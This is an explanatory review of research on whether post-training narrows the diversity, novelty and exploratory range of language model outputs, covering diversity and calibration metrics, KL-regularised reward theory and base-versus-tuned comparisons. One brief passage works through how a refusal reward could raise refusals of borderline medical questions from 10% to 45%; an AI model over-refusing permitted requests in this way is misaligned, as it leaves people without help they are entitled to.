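# Whether safety, correctness and calibration training reduce exploratory and novel output in language models

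## How novelty and calibration are defined and measured

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers make one in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, which developers use to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, gets facts right, admits ignorance and refuses harmful requests. Since at least 2023, researchers have reported that post-trained models give more uniform answers than their base models. They disagree about the cause, about how much of the lost variety was worth having, and about whether the same training also makes models less original.

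The effect is plainest when a model is asked for a random digit. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) made this request to two versions of Olmo 3, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, and measured the probability of each digit from 0 to 9. The base model gave every digit between 5.7% and 13.6%. The post-trained version, called Think, gave 69.4% to the digit 3 and 15.5% to 7, leaving about 15% for the other eight digits. Creative requests show something similar. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1, another open model, for four-line poems about coffee. One poem from the base model begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine". Poems from two post-trained versions, made by different developers, begin "In brewed aroma delight takes flight" and "Rich aroma fills the air".

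No developer set out to reward Olmo for favouring the number 3, and comparing the two versions of the model cannot show which reward caused this preference. Several rounds of training lie between them, each with its own data and its own criteria for a good answer.

### What each stage of post-training rewards

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers released a copy of the model after every stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes how the Think version was trained. Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, here about 2.3 million examples of worked reasoning written by two other models. SFT trains the model to give high probability to each token of the example, and it gives no credit for a different answer that is equally good.

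The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Olmo's developers used about 200,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also trains the model towards the answers judges prefer, but it adds a step. People compare answers, developers train a second model to predict which ones people will prefer, and they then train the language model to score well with that second model.

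Olmo's last training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model generates attempts at about 105,000 prompts, and an automatic check, such as comparing an answer to a math problem with the known answer or running a program against tests, determines which attempts are rewarded. Olmo's recipe omits the KL penalty used in many reinforcement learning recipes, which discourages the model from moving away from the probabilities of a reference model, usually the model as it was at the start of the stage.

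Correctness, calibration and harmlessness do not each correspond to one of these stages. RLVR rewards correctness directly, but SFT examples teach it too. Harmlessness training rewards refusing or softening harmful content, and Dhingra (2026) notes in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that developers pursue safety through both SFT and preference training. A developer who wants honest uncertainty usually has to change the scoring within a stage, for instance by giving some credit for "I don't know". A study that finds a large fall in variety during DPO therefore identifies the stage where the fall occurs, but attributing it to a particular reward requires a further argument or experiment.

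### Diversity, novelty, quality and exploration

Researchers often use "diversity" for four separate properties. In the strict sense, diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another, and a diversity collapse is a large drop in diversity from a base model to its post-trained version. Novelty is how far an answer departs from what people or models have already produced, so measuring it requires an outside record of that work. Quality is how well an answer serves its purpose. Exploration is how readily a model proposes or attempts answers that, by its own estimate, are unlikely to be right.

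Suppose a baker asks several models, ten times each, why the bread has stopped rising. One model gives ten different causes, all found in baking manuals, such as stale yeast, a cold kitchen and too much salt. Its answers are diverse and sensible, but none is novel. A second model answers all ten times that a new detergent has left a residue in the proving tubs. If nobody has suggested that before, the answer is novel, and it may even be right, but the ten answers have no diversity. The answer is also not exploratory if the model rates detergent as the most likely cause. A third model blames the moon, the wallpaper and the baker's surname, so its answers are diverse and novel but useless. A fourth model gives stale yeast as the probable cause and adds that there is perhaps a one in twenty chance that someone doubled the salt, which the baker could settle by checking the recipe card. The salt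 suggestion is in every manual, but it is exploratory because the model raised it despite rating it unlikely.

The measured effect of training on diversity, even in the strict sense, depends on which differences are counted, so two studies can report opposite effects and both be right. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that diversity is meaningful only once someone has specified which differences matter, since a model can use a wide vocabulary to say the same thing repeatedly. In a review of earlier work, *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models had more varied wording but less varied meaning than their base models. It also cites a finding that preference training reduced variety less across different prompts than among answers to a single prompt.

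Human judgements of quality and novelty also diverge. West and Potts had separate groups of people compare the same poems for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Preference rankings correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and not at all with originality (−0.08). The evaluation was small (720 comparisons), but the result is relevant because preference training learns from preference judgements.

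### Measures of variety

Researchers most commonly measure diversity with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They sample several answers to a prompt, compute a distance for each pair (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists) and average the distances. Karouzos and colleagues use 16 answers per prompt, which makes 120 pairs. An average near 0 means the answers all have nearly the same meaning.

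Averages of this kind have a weakness that Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out: they flatten as variety grows. Their alternative comes from ecology, where researchers express the mix of species in a habitat as an effective number of species. To compute a Vendi score for *n* answers, one fills an *n* × *n* table with the similarity of every answer to every other (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated), divides the table by *n* and finds its eigenvalues λ₁ … λₙ. These add up to 1 and behave like the shares of separate ideas in the sample. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

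VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The contrast shows up if 16 answers fall evenly into groups, with identical answers inside each group and unrelated ones between groups.

| Distinct ideas among 16 answers | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 8 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 16 |

Going from 8 distinct ideas to 16 doubles the Vendi score but barely changes the average distance. The score is also lower when some ideas appear much more often than others. For example, fifteen copies of one idea and one copy of another score 1.26. The score does not measure quality, so sixteen distinct but nonsensical ideas would score 16. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend pairing it with a separate measure of quality.

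Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether 21 such measures could correctly rank collections of data by diversity. They built the collections to differ in the number of categories, in how evenly the items fell across them, or in how far apart the categories lay, so the correct ranking was known. They advise against mean pairwise distance altogether. For general use, they rank the Vendi score second, behind a graph-based measure. They also found that the choice of embedding model changed how well some measures performed. These results may not carry over to post-training research, because each collection held 10,000 items and a typical study of model answers has a dozen or two per prompt.

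Other studies count distinct answers instead of measuring distances between them. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this is done for NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended questions. A classifier takes the answers in order and judges whether each one is functionally equivalent to any earlier answer. Despite the benchmark's name, this count measures diversity as defined above, because it compares a model's answers only with each other and not with what already exists.

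For problems with checkable answers, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. A model with a 20% chance on each independent attempt has a pass@16 of 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. The measure is useful for comparing models with the same average accuracy. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on a single attempt, but with sixteen attempts the first solves nearly every problem and the second still scores 50%. For this reason, *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average success alongside coverage, to distinguish a model that is right more often from one that solves harder problems.

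A model can get a high pass@k without being inventive. Blind guessing on a four-option quiz gives a pass@16 of 99%. A fall in variety may also be harmless, because some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measure embedding distance twice, over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones. If the distance falls across all answers but stays the same across the correct ones, most of the lost variety came from errors.

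### Tests of originality

Psychologists have long measured people's originality with divergent-thinking tests. The best known is the Alternative Uses Test, which J. P. Guilford introduced in the 1960s. People get a few minutes to list uses for an ordinary object such as a brick. Scorers count the uses (fluency) and the kinds of use (flexibility), and they rate originality either by judgement or by how few other people thought of the same use. Grinding the brick into pigment, for example, scores higher for originality than using it as a doorstop.

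Researchers now give the test to language models, but fluency is not very informative for a program that can go on listing uses indefinitely, and the models' pretraining data very likely included published answers. The rarity score comes closer to measuring novelty than any measure above, because it compares an answer with a pool of other people's answers. However, the score depends on who is in the pool, and a use that is rare among two hundred students may be the standard reply of every chatbot. Rios-Sialer's definition of rarity helps with the narrower problem of reworded answers. It counts a text as rare only if similar texts are also rare, so rewording a common answer like "doorstop" does not make it count as rare.

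Neither these tests nor the variety metrics measure exploration. To distinguish a speculative answer from a confident error, a researcher has to know what probability the model assigned to the answer being correct, and how reliable that probability is.

### Two senses of calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Researchers use the word for two different things in language models. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by what each is supposed to match.

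Confidence calibration is agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. A calibrated model can still make many errors, since it should be wrong three times in ten when it states 70% confidence. Sampling calibration is agreement between how often a model gives each answer and the distribution the user asked for. Olmo's Think version fails at this when, asked for a random digit, it returns 3 two times out of three, though it might correctly state that each digit should have a 10% chance. Hu and colleagues describe the same gap for biased coins, where a model told that the coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat the figure without producing heads at that rate. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) argues that random number generators are not enough, because in many requests the distribution is only implicit and nobody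 can list the valid outputs in advance. Choosing surnames for the characters in a novel would be an example.

A researcher can ask a model the same factual question many times, group the answers by meaning, and treat the share of answers in each group as the model's confidence in that answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models are calibrated by this measure. Variation between samples therefore provides information about the model's confidence, and training that made every sample identical would remove that information even if accuracy rose. Calibration on single tokens guarantees much less. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a model may predict the next word with perfectly calibrated probabilities and still favour a falsehood, because the falsehood is a plausible continuation.

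Researchers mostly measure confidence calibration with two scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

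ECE doesn't measure whether a model's confidence helps a user pick out the correct answers, but the Brier score partly does. For example, one model claims 90% confidence on five questions and gets four right, then claims 60% on another five and gets two right. The gaps between its confidence and its accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so its ECE is 0.15, and its Brier score is 0.225. A second model claims 60% on all ten questions and gets six right. Its ECE is a perfect zero, but only because it gives its average accuracy as its confidence every time, so a user can't tell which answers are more likely to be right. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's, even though both models got six right.

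A model that is unsure can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer, or hedge, meaning that it answers and states its doubt. The difference matters for exploration because an unlikely idea is lost when the model abstains but still reaches the reader when it hedges. Hedging is also compatible with good calibration, since a wrong idea offered at 5% confidence adds only 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors that is averaged to give the Brier score.

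### When variation is an error

Dhingra's framework places answers on a scale from uniform to varied, and which end is better depends on the task's purpose. If a model is asked ten times for the capital of France and names two different cities, at least one answer is wrong. But when someone asks ten times for birthday present ideas for an uncle, a repeated suggestion is of no use to them.

The four words of the title stand for four contexts. In epistemic tasks, where the aim is factual correctness, variation shows up as hallucination ("madness"). In interactional tasks, such as brainstorming and fiction, users want variation ("magic"). Societal tasks concern fair representation, so uniformity is a problem ("sin"), as when a model fills its stories with the same few kinds of people. Safety tasks call for uniformity ("heaven"), because a model should keep to the same limits however a user phrases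 the request. Many prompts belong to several contexts at once. Dhingra's example is a person asking how to manage severe chronic pain, who needs consistent information about drug interactions but a wide range of treatment options. Whether outputs count as varied also depends on the level of description, since ten correct programs can have very different code and still compute the same result.

The safety part of this scheme is probably overstated. Dhingra describes refusal as excluding unsafe outputs, which doesn't constrain the rest of what a model can write. A model could refuse every request for a nerve agent and still write a hundred different poems about coffee. Similarly, training a model not to name wrong capitals need not narrow its ideas for birthday presents. If post-training also narrows harmless, open-ended answers, the cause must be how developers pursue safety and accuracy,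 because neither goal requires that narrowing.

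## What theory predicts about each kind of reward

A short calculation explains some of this narrowing. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the starting model, the reward and the strength of the penalty determine the probabilities that a perfectly trained model would assign to its answers. One can therefore check whether a reward favours a narrow set of answers before running an experiment. On a quick reading, other theoretical results seem to imply that a calibrated or original model has to make things up. Each of these results depends on assumptions, some of which don't hold in real training.

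### The optimum of KL-penalised training

Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives to an answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β is the price of each unit of it. The best possible model is

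π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a compact proof. Rearranging the formula shows that the reward equals β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into J leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every model, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. So at the optimum, each answer's probability is its old probability times exp(R/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

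Suppose someone asks for a name for a cat, and the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three equally good names. The table shows the optimum for β = 0.05 under four sets of rewards. The last column is the Vendi score, calculated as if the names were unrelated.

| Rewards | Probabilities after training | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 2.45 |
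| 1.1, 1, 1 | 0.92, 0.06, 0.02 | 1.39 |
| 1, 1, 1.1 | 0.37, 0.18, 0.45 | 2.82 |
| 1, 1.035, 1.090 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 |

If all three names earn the same reward, training leaves their probabilities unchanged. A reward advantage of 0.1 for the most common name multiplies its odds by e², about 7.4, and nearly eliminates the other two. The same advantage for the rarest name makes the model's output more varied than before. Reward training therefore doesn't inherently increase or reduce variety, at least at the optimum. The effect depends on whether answers that are already common earn higher or lower rewards than rare ones.

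An RLVR correctness reward gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. At this β, a gap of 1 divides a wrong answer's odds relative to a right one by about 485 million, so wrong answers practically vanish. The right answers keep their shares relative to one another. A preference reward comes from a model trained to predict human judgements, which will almost never give two poems the same score. Small score differences that nobody would defend as differences in quality can therefore have large effects on how often each poem is produced. DPO starts from the same formula, so the same prediction applies to it. SFT does not start from this formula, and its optimum is the distribution of the example answers.

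Harmlessness training should not affect coffee poems if it gives all harmless poems the same reward. It can, however, make a model refuse more borderline requests. If a model refuses a certain medical question 10% of the time, and refusing earns 0.1 more reward than any of its helpful answers, the formula predicts that refusals will rise to 45%. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on medical questions can also change how it writes poems. The formula neither predicts this effect nor rules it out.

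Correctness rewards reduce exploration more than they reduce variety. Suppose that, for some type of question, a model cannot tell which of two answers is right, although the first is right 60% of the time and the second 5%. Their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.05, and at β = 0.05 that gap multiplies the odds of the model giving the first answer rather than the second by e¹¹, or about 60,000. The model then almost never gives the second answer, even on the 5% of questions where it is right. Adding a Brier penalty for inaccurately stated confidence does not prevent this, because the combined reward averages p² for an answer with probability p of being right, which still rises with p.

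### Collapse at the optimum and on the way to it

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw a blunt conclusion from this formula. "Mode collapse" is the field's term for a model concentrating on one or a few of the answers it could give. They look at the ratio between two answers' probabilities at the optimum, where Z cancels:

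log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times likelier than one that was equally likely under the reference model. When two answers have equal rewards, the last term disappears, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. Weakening the penalty therefore never helps a rare correct answer catch up with a common correct one.

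Only the first of these findings describes a loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability, so a model that began with a skew and kept it fails their test. But equal rewards don't make any correct answer less likely than it was in the base model. They preserve an existing skew, which is a reasonable but separate criticism.

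*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the same formula as proof of the opposite claim, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. Those answers do keep some probability, which matters when β is large, but at β = 0.001 it can be so small that nobody would ever see them.

Researchers also disagree about the direction of the penalty. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. Many researchers call the first "mode-seeking" and the second "mode-covering", and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that the focus on reverse KL has led the field to overlook alternatives that could prevent diversity collapse in RLVR. By contrast, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reverse KL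 can leave a model's earlier knowledge undisturbed because it needs to move only some of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues think the direction matters less than either side supposes. Under both penalties, a flexible enough model can cover several answers, and equal rewards leave the rare correct answer less likely than the common one.

Their simplest experiment fits the theory poorly, because the model's output lost more variety than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally. Under the formula, the optimal model would keep its original ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one run ended with the model producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

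So training does not reliably reach the optimum, and the way the model is updated may be part of the reason. In the simplest form of the algorithm, each update changes an answer's score in proportion to π(y)(R(y) − R̄), where π(y) is the probability that the model gives that answer, R(y) is its reward and R̄ is the current average reward. Two correct answers earn the same reward, but while the model still makes mistakes, the answer it gives six times as often has its score raised six times as much. A weak KL penalty may be slow to undo the resulting gap. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards common answers to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, which removes the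 advantage of common outcomes.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to a second reason, which is that a real network may be unable to match the ideal distribution. The derivation assumes that the model can take on any set of probabilities, including the ideal one in which every valid answer keeps its share and every invalid one has none. Suppose the reference model is right half the time, and the network can either keep its full variety and be right 98% of the time, or always repeat one correct answer that the reference model gave once in a thousand. Repeating earns 0.02 more reward but adds about 6.3 units of KL divergence. At β = 0.05, the penalty for the extra divergence is about 0.3, so the varied model scores higher overall. At β = 0.001, the penalty is only about 0.006, so repeating scores higher. In this example, a weak penalty produces a collapse even though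 all correct answers earn the same reward.

Some training recipes, including Olmo 3's, have no KL penalty. Under these recipes, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies among fifty correct answers, so the objective does not reward the model for keeping a variety of answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which implements the last row of the cat-name table as an algorithm. It gives every answer above a quality threshold the bonus that would make it as likely as the most common good answer. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to open-ended prompts. The starting model averaged 4.01, two standard algorithms 3.96 and 3.88, and the two versions of MARA 4.14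 and 4.62. Standard errors were about 0.25, so only 4.62 is much of a gain, and every method reduced average embedding distance below the starting model's. In a drug-design task, MARA found more high-scoring molecules on average than the standard algorithm, but they did not form more structurally distinct groups. The method also depends on the threshold being reliable, since a rare, bad answer that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold gets the same bonus.

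### Raters who prefer the familiar

If rewards that favour common answers cause the damage, it matters whether human judgements have that tendency. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and more readily believe what is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias, and they model the reward as

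R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise

R_true is the answer's true quality, and α is how much extra credit raters give for familiarity. A base model's probability for the text serves as a proxy for how familiar it is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, and three equally good cat names with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 move to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. When answers are otherwise tied, as they often are in creative work, a slight preference for familiar ones is enough to cause this shift, even if raters don't dislike the rare name.

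*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a collection of model answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair matched on prompt and correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

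The bias is probably real, but those numbers are less certain than they look. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is both more probable and more helpful, so part of α may be a preference for good prose. Putting 0.57 into the exponent also would not give the size of the collapse, because the estimate uses average log-probability per token and a ratings scale, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer and the units of the reward. Typicality bias also cannot explain the model that learned to say only 1, since no human rated its answers.

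The remedy requires no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with its probability. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list. Average diversity scores rose from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes, on a scale where 100 is the maximum. People who compared pairs of outputs also rated them as more diverse, though the change for poems was modest, from 1.90 to 2.39 on a four-point scale. The paper reports that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

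A plain request for a list, without probabilities, raised the scores to 18.3, 29.6 and 58.8, which accounts for well over half of each gain from Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the method about as good as, or worse than, a simple request for all possible answers. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the simple request for 100 answers and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Llama 8B reached 92.4% and 89.3%.

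Both kinds of request show that much of the lost variety is still in the model and that a different prompt can bring it out. They do not show that typicality bias caused the loss, because asking for a list would recover the same variety after any process that sharpened the model's answers to direct requests, including a badly tuned correctness reward.

### Why a calibrated model invents facts

The KL formula describes how rewards change a base model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) examines what a good base model is like before any reward is applied. It distinguishes arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from any rule, from systematic ones such as 572 < 120,523. Its example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday.

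Suppose that half of all posts about lunch report something that appears nowhere else in the training text. By the Good–Turing estimate, about half of new lunch posts will also report something that is not in the training text. A model that imitates the text faithfully must therefore give about half of its probability to new lunches. It has no way to distinguish the new lunches that happened from those that did not, and because the latter vastly outnumber the former, nearly all of that half goes to lunches that never happened.

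In their simplest version, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. If there are a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, and half of the facts appear once, the last two terms total less than 0.01. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 49% of its statements about lunch.

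Calibration in this theorem compares how often the model produces a piece of information with how often people write it, so it resembles sampling calibration with the training text as the target. It does not measure stated confidence. A model that declines to invent a lunch, or offers one and calls it a guess, could still be perfectly calibrated in its stated confidence.

Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes that documents are independent draws from an unchanging world, that each contains at most one fact and no errors, and that the model writes without a prompt. Real training violates all of these assumptions. They chose ideal conditions to show that models can hallucinate even without bad data, and they expect prompts to increase hallucination, if anything. The result depends more on two further assumptions, that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and that no unseen fact is much more likely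 than the others. The second fails when people are predictable. For example, if a man eats the same lunch every day, the model can learn that pattern, which weakens the bound on hallucination.

The theorem does not cover systematic facts or facts that appear many times in the training text. The titles of published articles mostly belong to the second group, so the theorem does not imply that a model must invent references. Kalai and Vempala also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their lower bound on hallucination falls as miscalibration rises, and post-training can make a model much less calibrated. For example, a model that repeated only lunches it had seen would never be wrong about lunch, but its miscalibration would be about one half. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning as an example of this trade-off, while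 noting that the charts measure calibration on a multiple-choice test. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) later attributed hallucination partly to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

A model that stops making up new arbitrary factual claims, such as what someone ate for lunch, does become less varied in one respect, but nearly all of those claims were false. Nothing in the theorem implies that the model would also stop producing new metaphors or proofs.

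### Whether coherent text has to be less varied

Facts seen once cause a different problem in long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies another kind of calibration, which compares a model's entropy with its log loss. Entropy is the model's average uncertainty about its next token as it writes. Log loss measures how poorly it predicts human text. The model is entropy calibrated when the two are equal.

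Base models start a text near that balance and then drift away from it. Occasionally a model picks a rare token and must then continue from it. Because its training data contained little similar text, its predictions become less certain, and it is more likely to pick another odd token. Entropy rises and the writing becomes incoherent. In tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters, the error shrank very slowly with size on Wikipedia articles and stories, and moderately on computer code. Cao and colleagues explain the difference by how many rare items each kind of text contains. Prose has so many that adding training data always introduces more that appear only once. They calculate that where the error falls with an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold improvement needs ten billion times as much data.

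Developers deal with the drift by cutting off unlikely tokens or by lowering the temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Both methods lower entropy and raise log loss, which Cao and colleagues use to measure lost diversity. A higher log loss on human text means the model assigns that text less probability, so it no longer covers some of what people write. Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss, and it left the largest models with too little entropy.

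They then prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure scores each candidate token by its probability and by how uncertain the model would be about everything after it. Suppose two words each have a 2% chance of coming next, and the expected entropy of the rest of the passage is 10 units after the first word and 40 after the second. With a weight of 0.05 on future entropy, the first word becomes about 4.5 times likelier than the second. A cut-off would have treated both words alike, but this procedure keeps the unusual word that the model can continue with less uncertainty and suppresses the other. The adjusted model comes close to balance, and its log loss is no higher than before.

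The proof assumes that a second set of models can learn to predict future entropy accurately, which is plausible but untested. Nobody could run the procedure as it stands, because it needs a separate predictor for every position in the text and every candidate token. The result is still useful as a counterexample to the idea that making long text coherent must reduce its variety, though every method in current use does reduce it. The result does not extend to novelty, because log loss rewards a model for covering what people have written, not for going beyond it.

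### Whether original text has to be false

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make a much stronger claim, that creativity and factuality are "fundamentally at odds" in language models. One of their arguments uses an equation in which accuracy plus a weighted measure of creativity equals a constant, the model's capacity, so more of one means less of the other. But they introduce the equation as a natural framework and do not derive it, so the argument assumes the trade-off it is meant to prove. The equation also implies that no change to a model of fixed capacity could improve both.

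Their other argument starts with a model that can produce only what its training data contain. They reason that such a model would never hallucinate or write anything new. To be original, it must give some probability to text outside the data, and that text is a hallucination when it introduces factual errors. They conclude, following earlier work, that improvisation requires hallucination.

The qualification about errors defeats the conclusion, because new text need not contain errors. The sum 48,211 + 7,396 = 55,607 is correct and has probably never appeared in print. A new program can pass all its tests, and a new line of verse about coffee is neither true nor false. Kalai and Vempala's exemption for systematic facts covers the sum, because a model that can learn the rule can give correct answers beyond its examples. The argument's premise is also wrong, since a model confined to its training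 data would repeat the errors in that data. Mohsin and colleagues themselves put demonstrably false claims at 2–3% of common web collections.

The paper also proves that every language model must answer some questions incorrectly. These proofs don't support the claim about originality, because they would also apply to a model that only repeated itself. The paper acknowledges that in creative writing, where many continuations are acceptable, a model can vary its output without becoming less correct.

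When a question has one right answer and the model has not learned it, raising the temperature produces more varied answers, and most of the additional ones are wrong. Raising it for a story produces more varied stories. Mohsin and colleagues observe that models have no explicit way to distinguish the two situations, so a developer who uses one temperature for everything has to accept either more factual errors or less varied fiction.

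## Released models compared with their base versions

Theory doesn't establish how much variety post-training removes. The simplest way to measure this is to give the same prompts to a released assistant and to the base model its developers started from. The two share their pretraining, so any difference in their answers comes from what the developers did afterwards.

### Random choices, games and poems

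West and Potts compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The post-trained versions came from Meta, the model's developer, and from Tulu 3, an openly published post-training recipe. They asked each version for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. By a standard measure, the post-trained versions' answers were at least about ten times further from an even spread than the base models' answers, mainly because they kept choosing 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference, as the KL formula predicts if common answers earn slightly more reward. Every 70B version's answers were less evenly spread than those of its 8B counterpart.

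Asking for ten numbers at once made every version's output more even, and three of the four post-trained 70B versions were then more even than the base because they avoided repeats. A truly random sequence of this kind most often contains three repeated numbers, as the base models' sequences did, while every post-trained version's sequences most often contained none. Asking for lists recovers variety, as Zhang and colleagues found with jokes and poems, but here the post-trained models spread their numbers out instead of drawing them at random.

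Predictability is a disadvantage in games where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had each version play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the probabilities of the model's next move and countered the most likely one. In a version of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, the program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

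| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Full Tulu 3 | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models were also exploitable, but much less so. In rock-paper-scissors, they typically gave their most likely move a probability of about one half, where a third would be ideal. Meta's 70B version gave one move a probability of almost 1 in some rounds. The post-trained versions also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern common in people.

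These are harsh conditions, since few real opponents can read a model's probabilities. A model with a random number generator would also have no trouble. West and Potts add that losing this ability may even be good for safety, because mixed strategies are mostly useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

Each poetry contest had fifteen entries, five from each of three versions of a 70B model. The base model's poems won on originality for all four topics, on overall preference for one, and on pleasantness for none, although their median rank on preference was only 10.5 out of 15. The best single poem decides a contest, so these results are most relevant to a user who is willing to read five poems and keep one.

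### Invented people

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which had preference training. Each version was asked to invent 100 customers and write each customer's review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers covered all 16 Myers–Briggs personality types and ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70. The chat model's customers covered six types and were all aged between 28 and 35. Nearly all were women, and nearly all were delighted with the machine. The base model's customers were not representative either, since about 80% were men.

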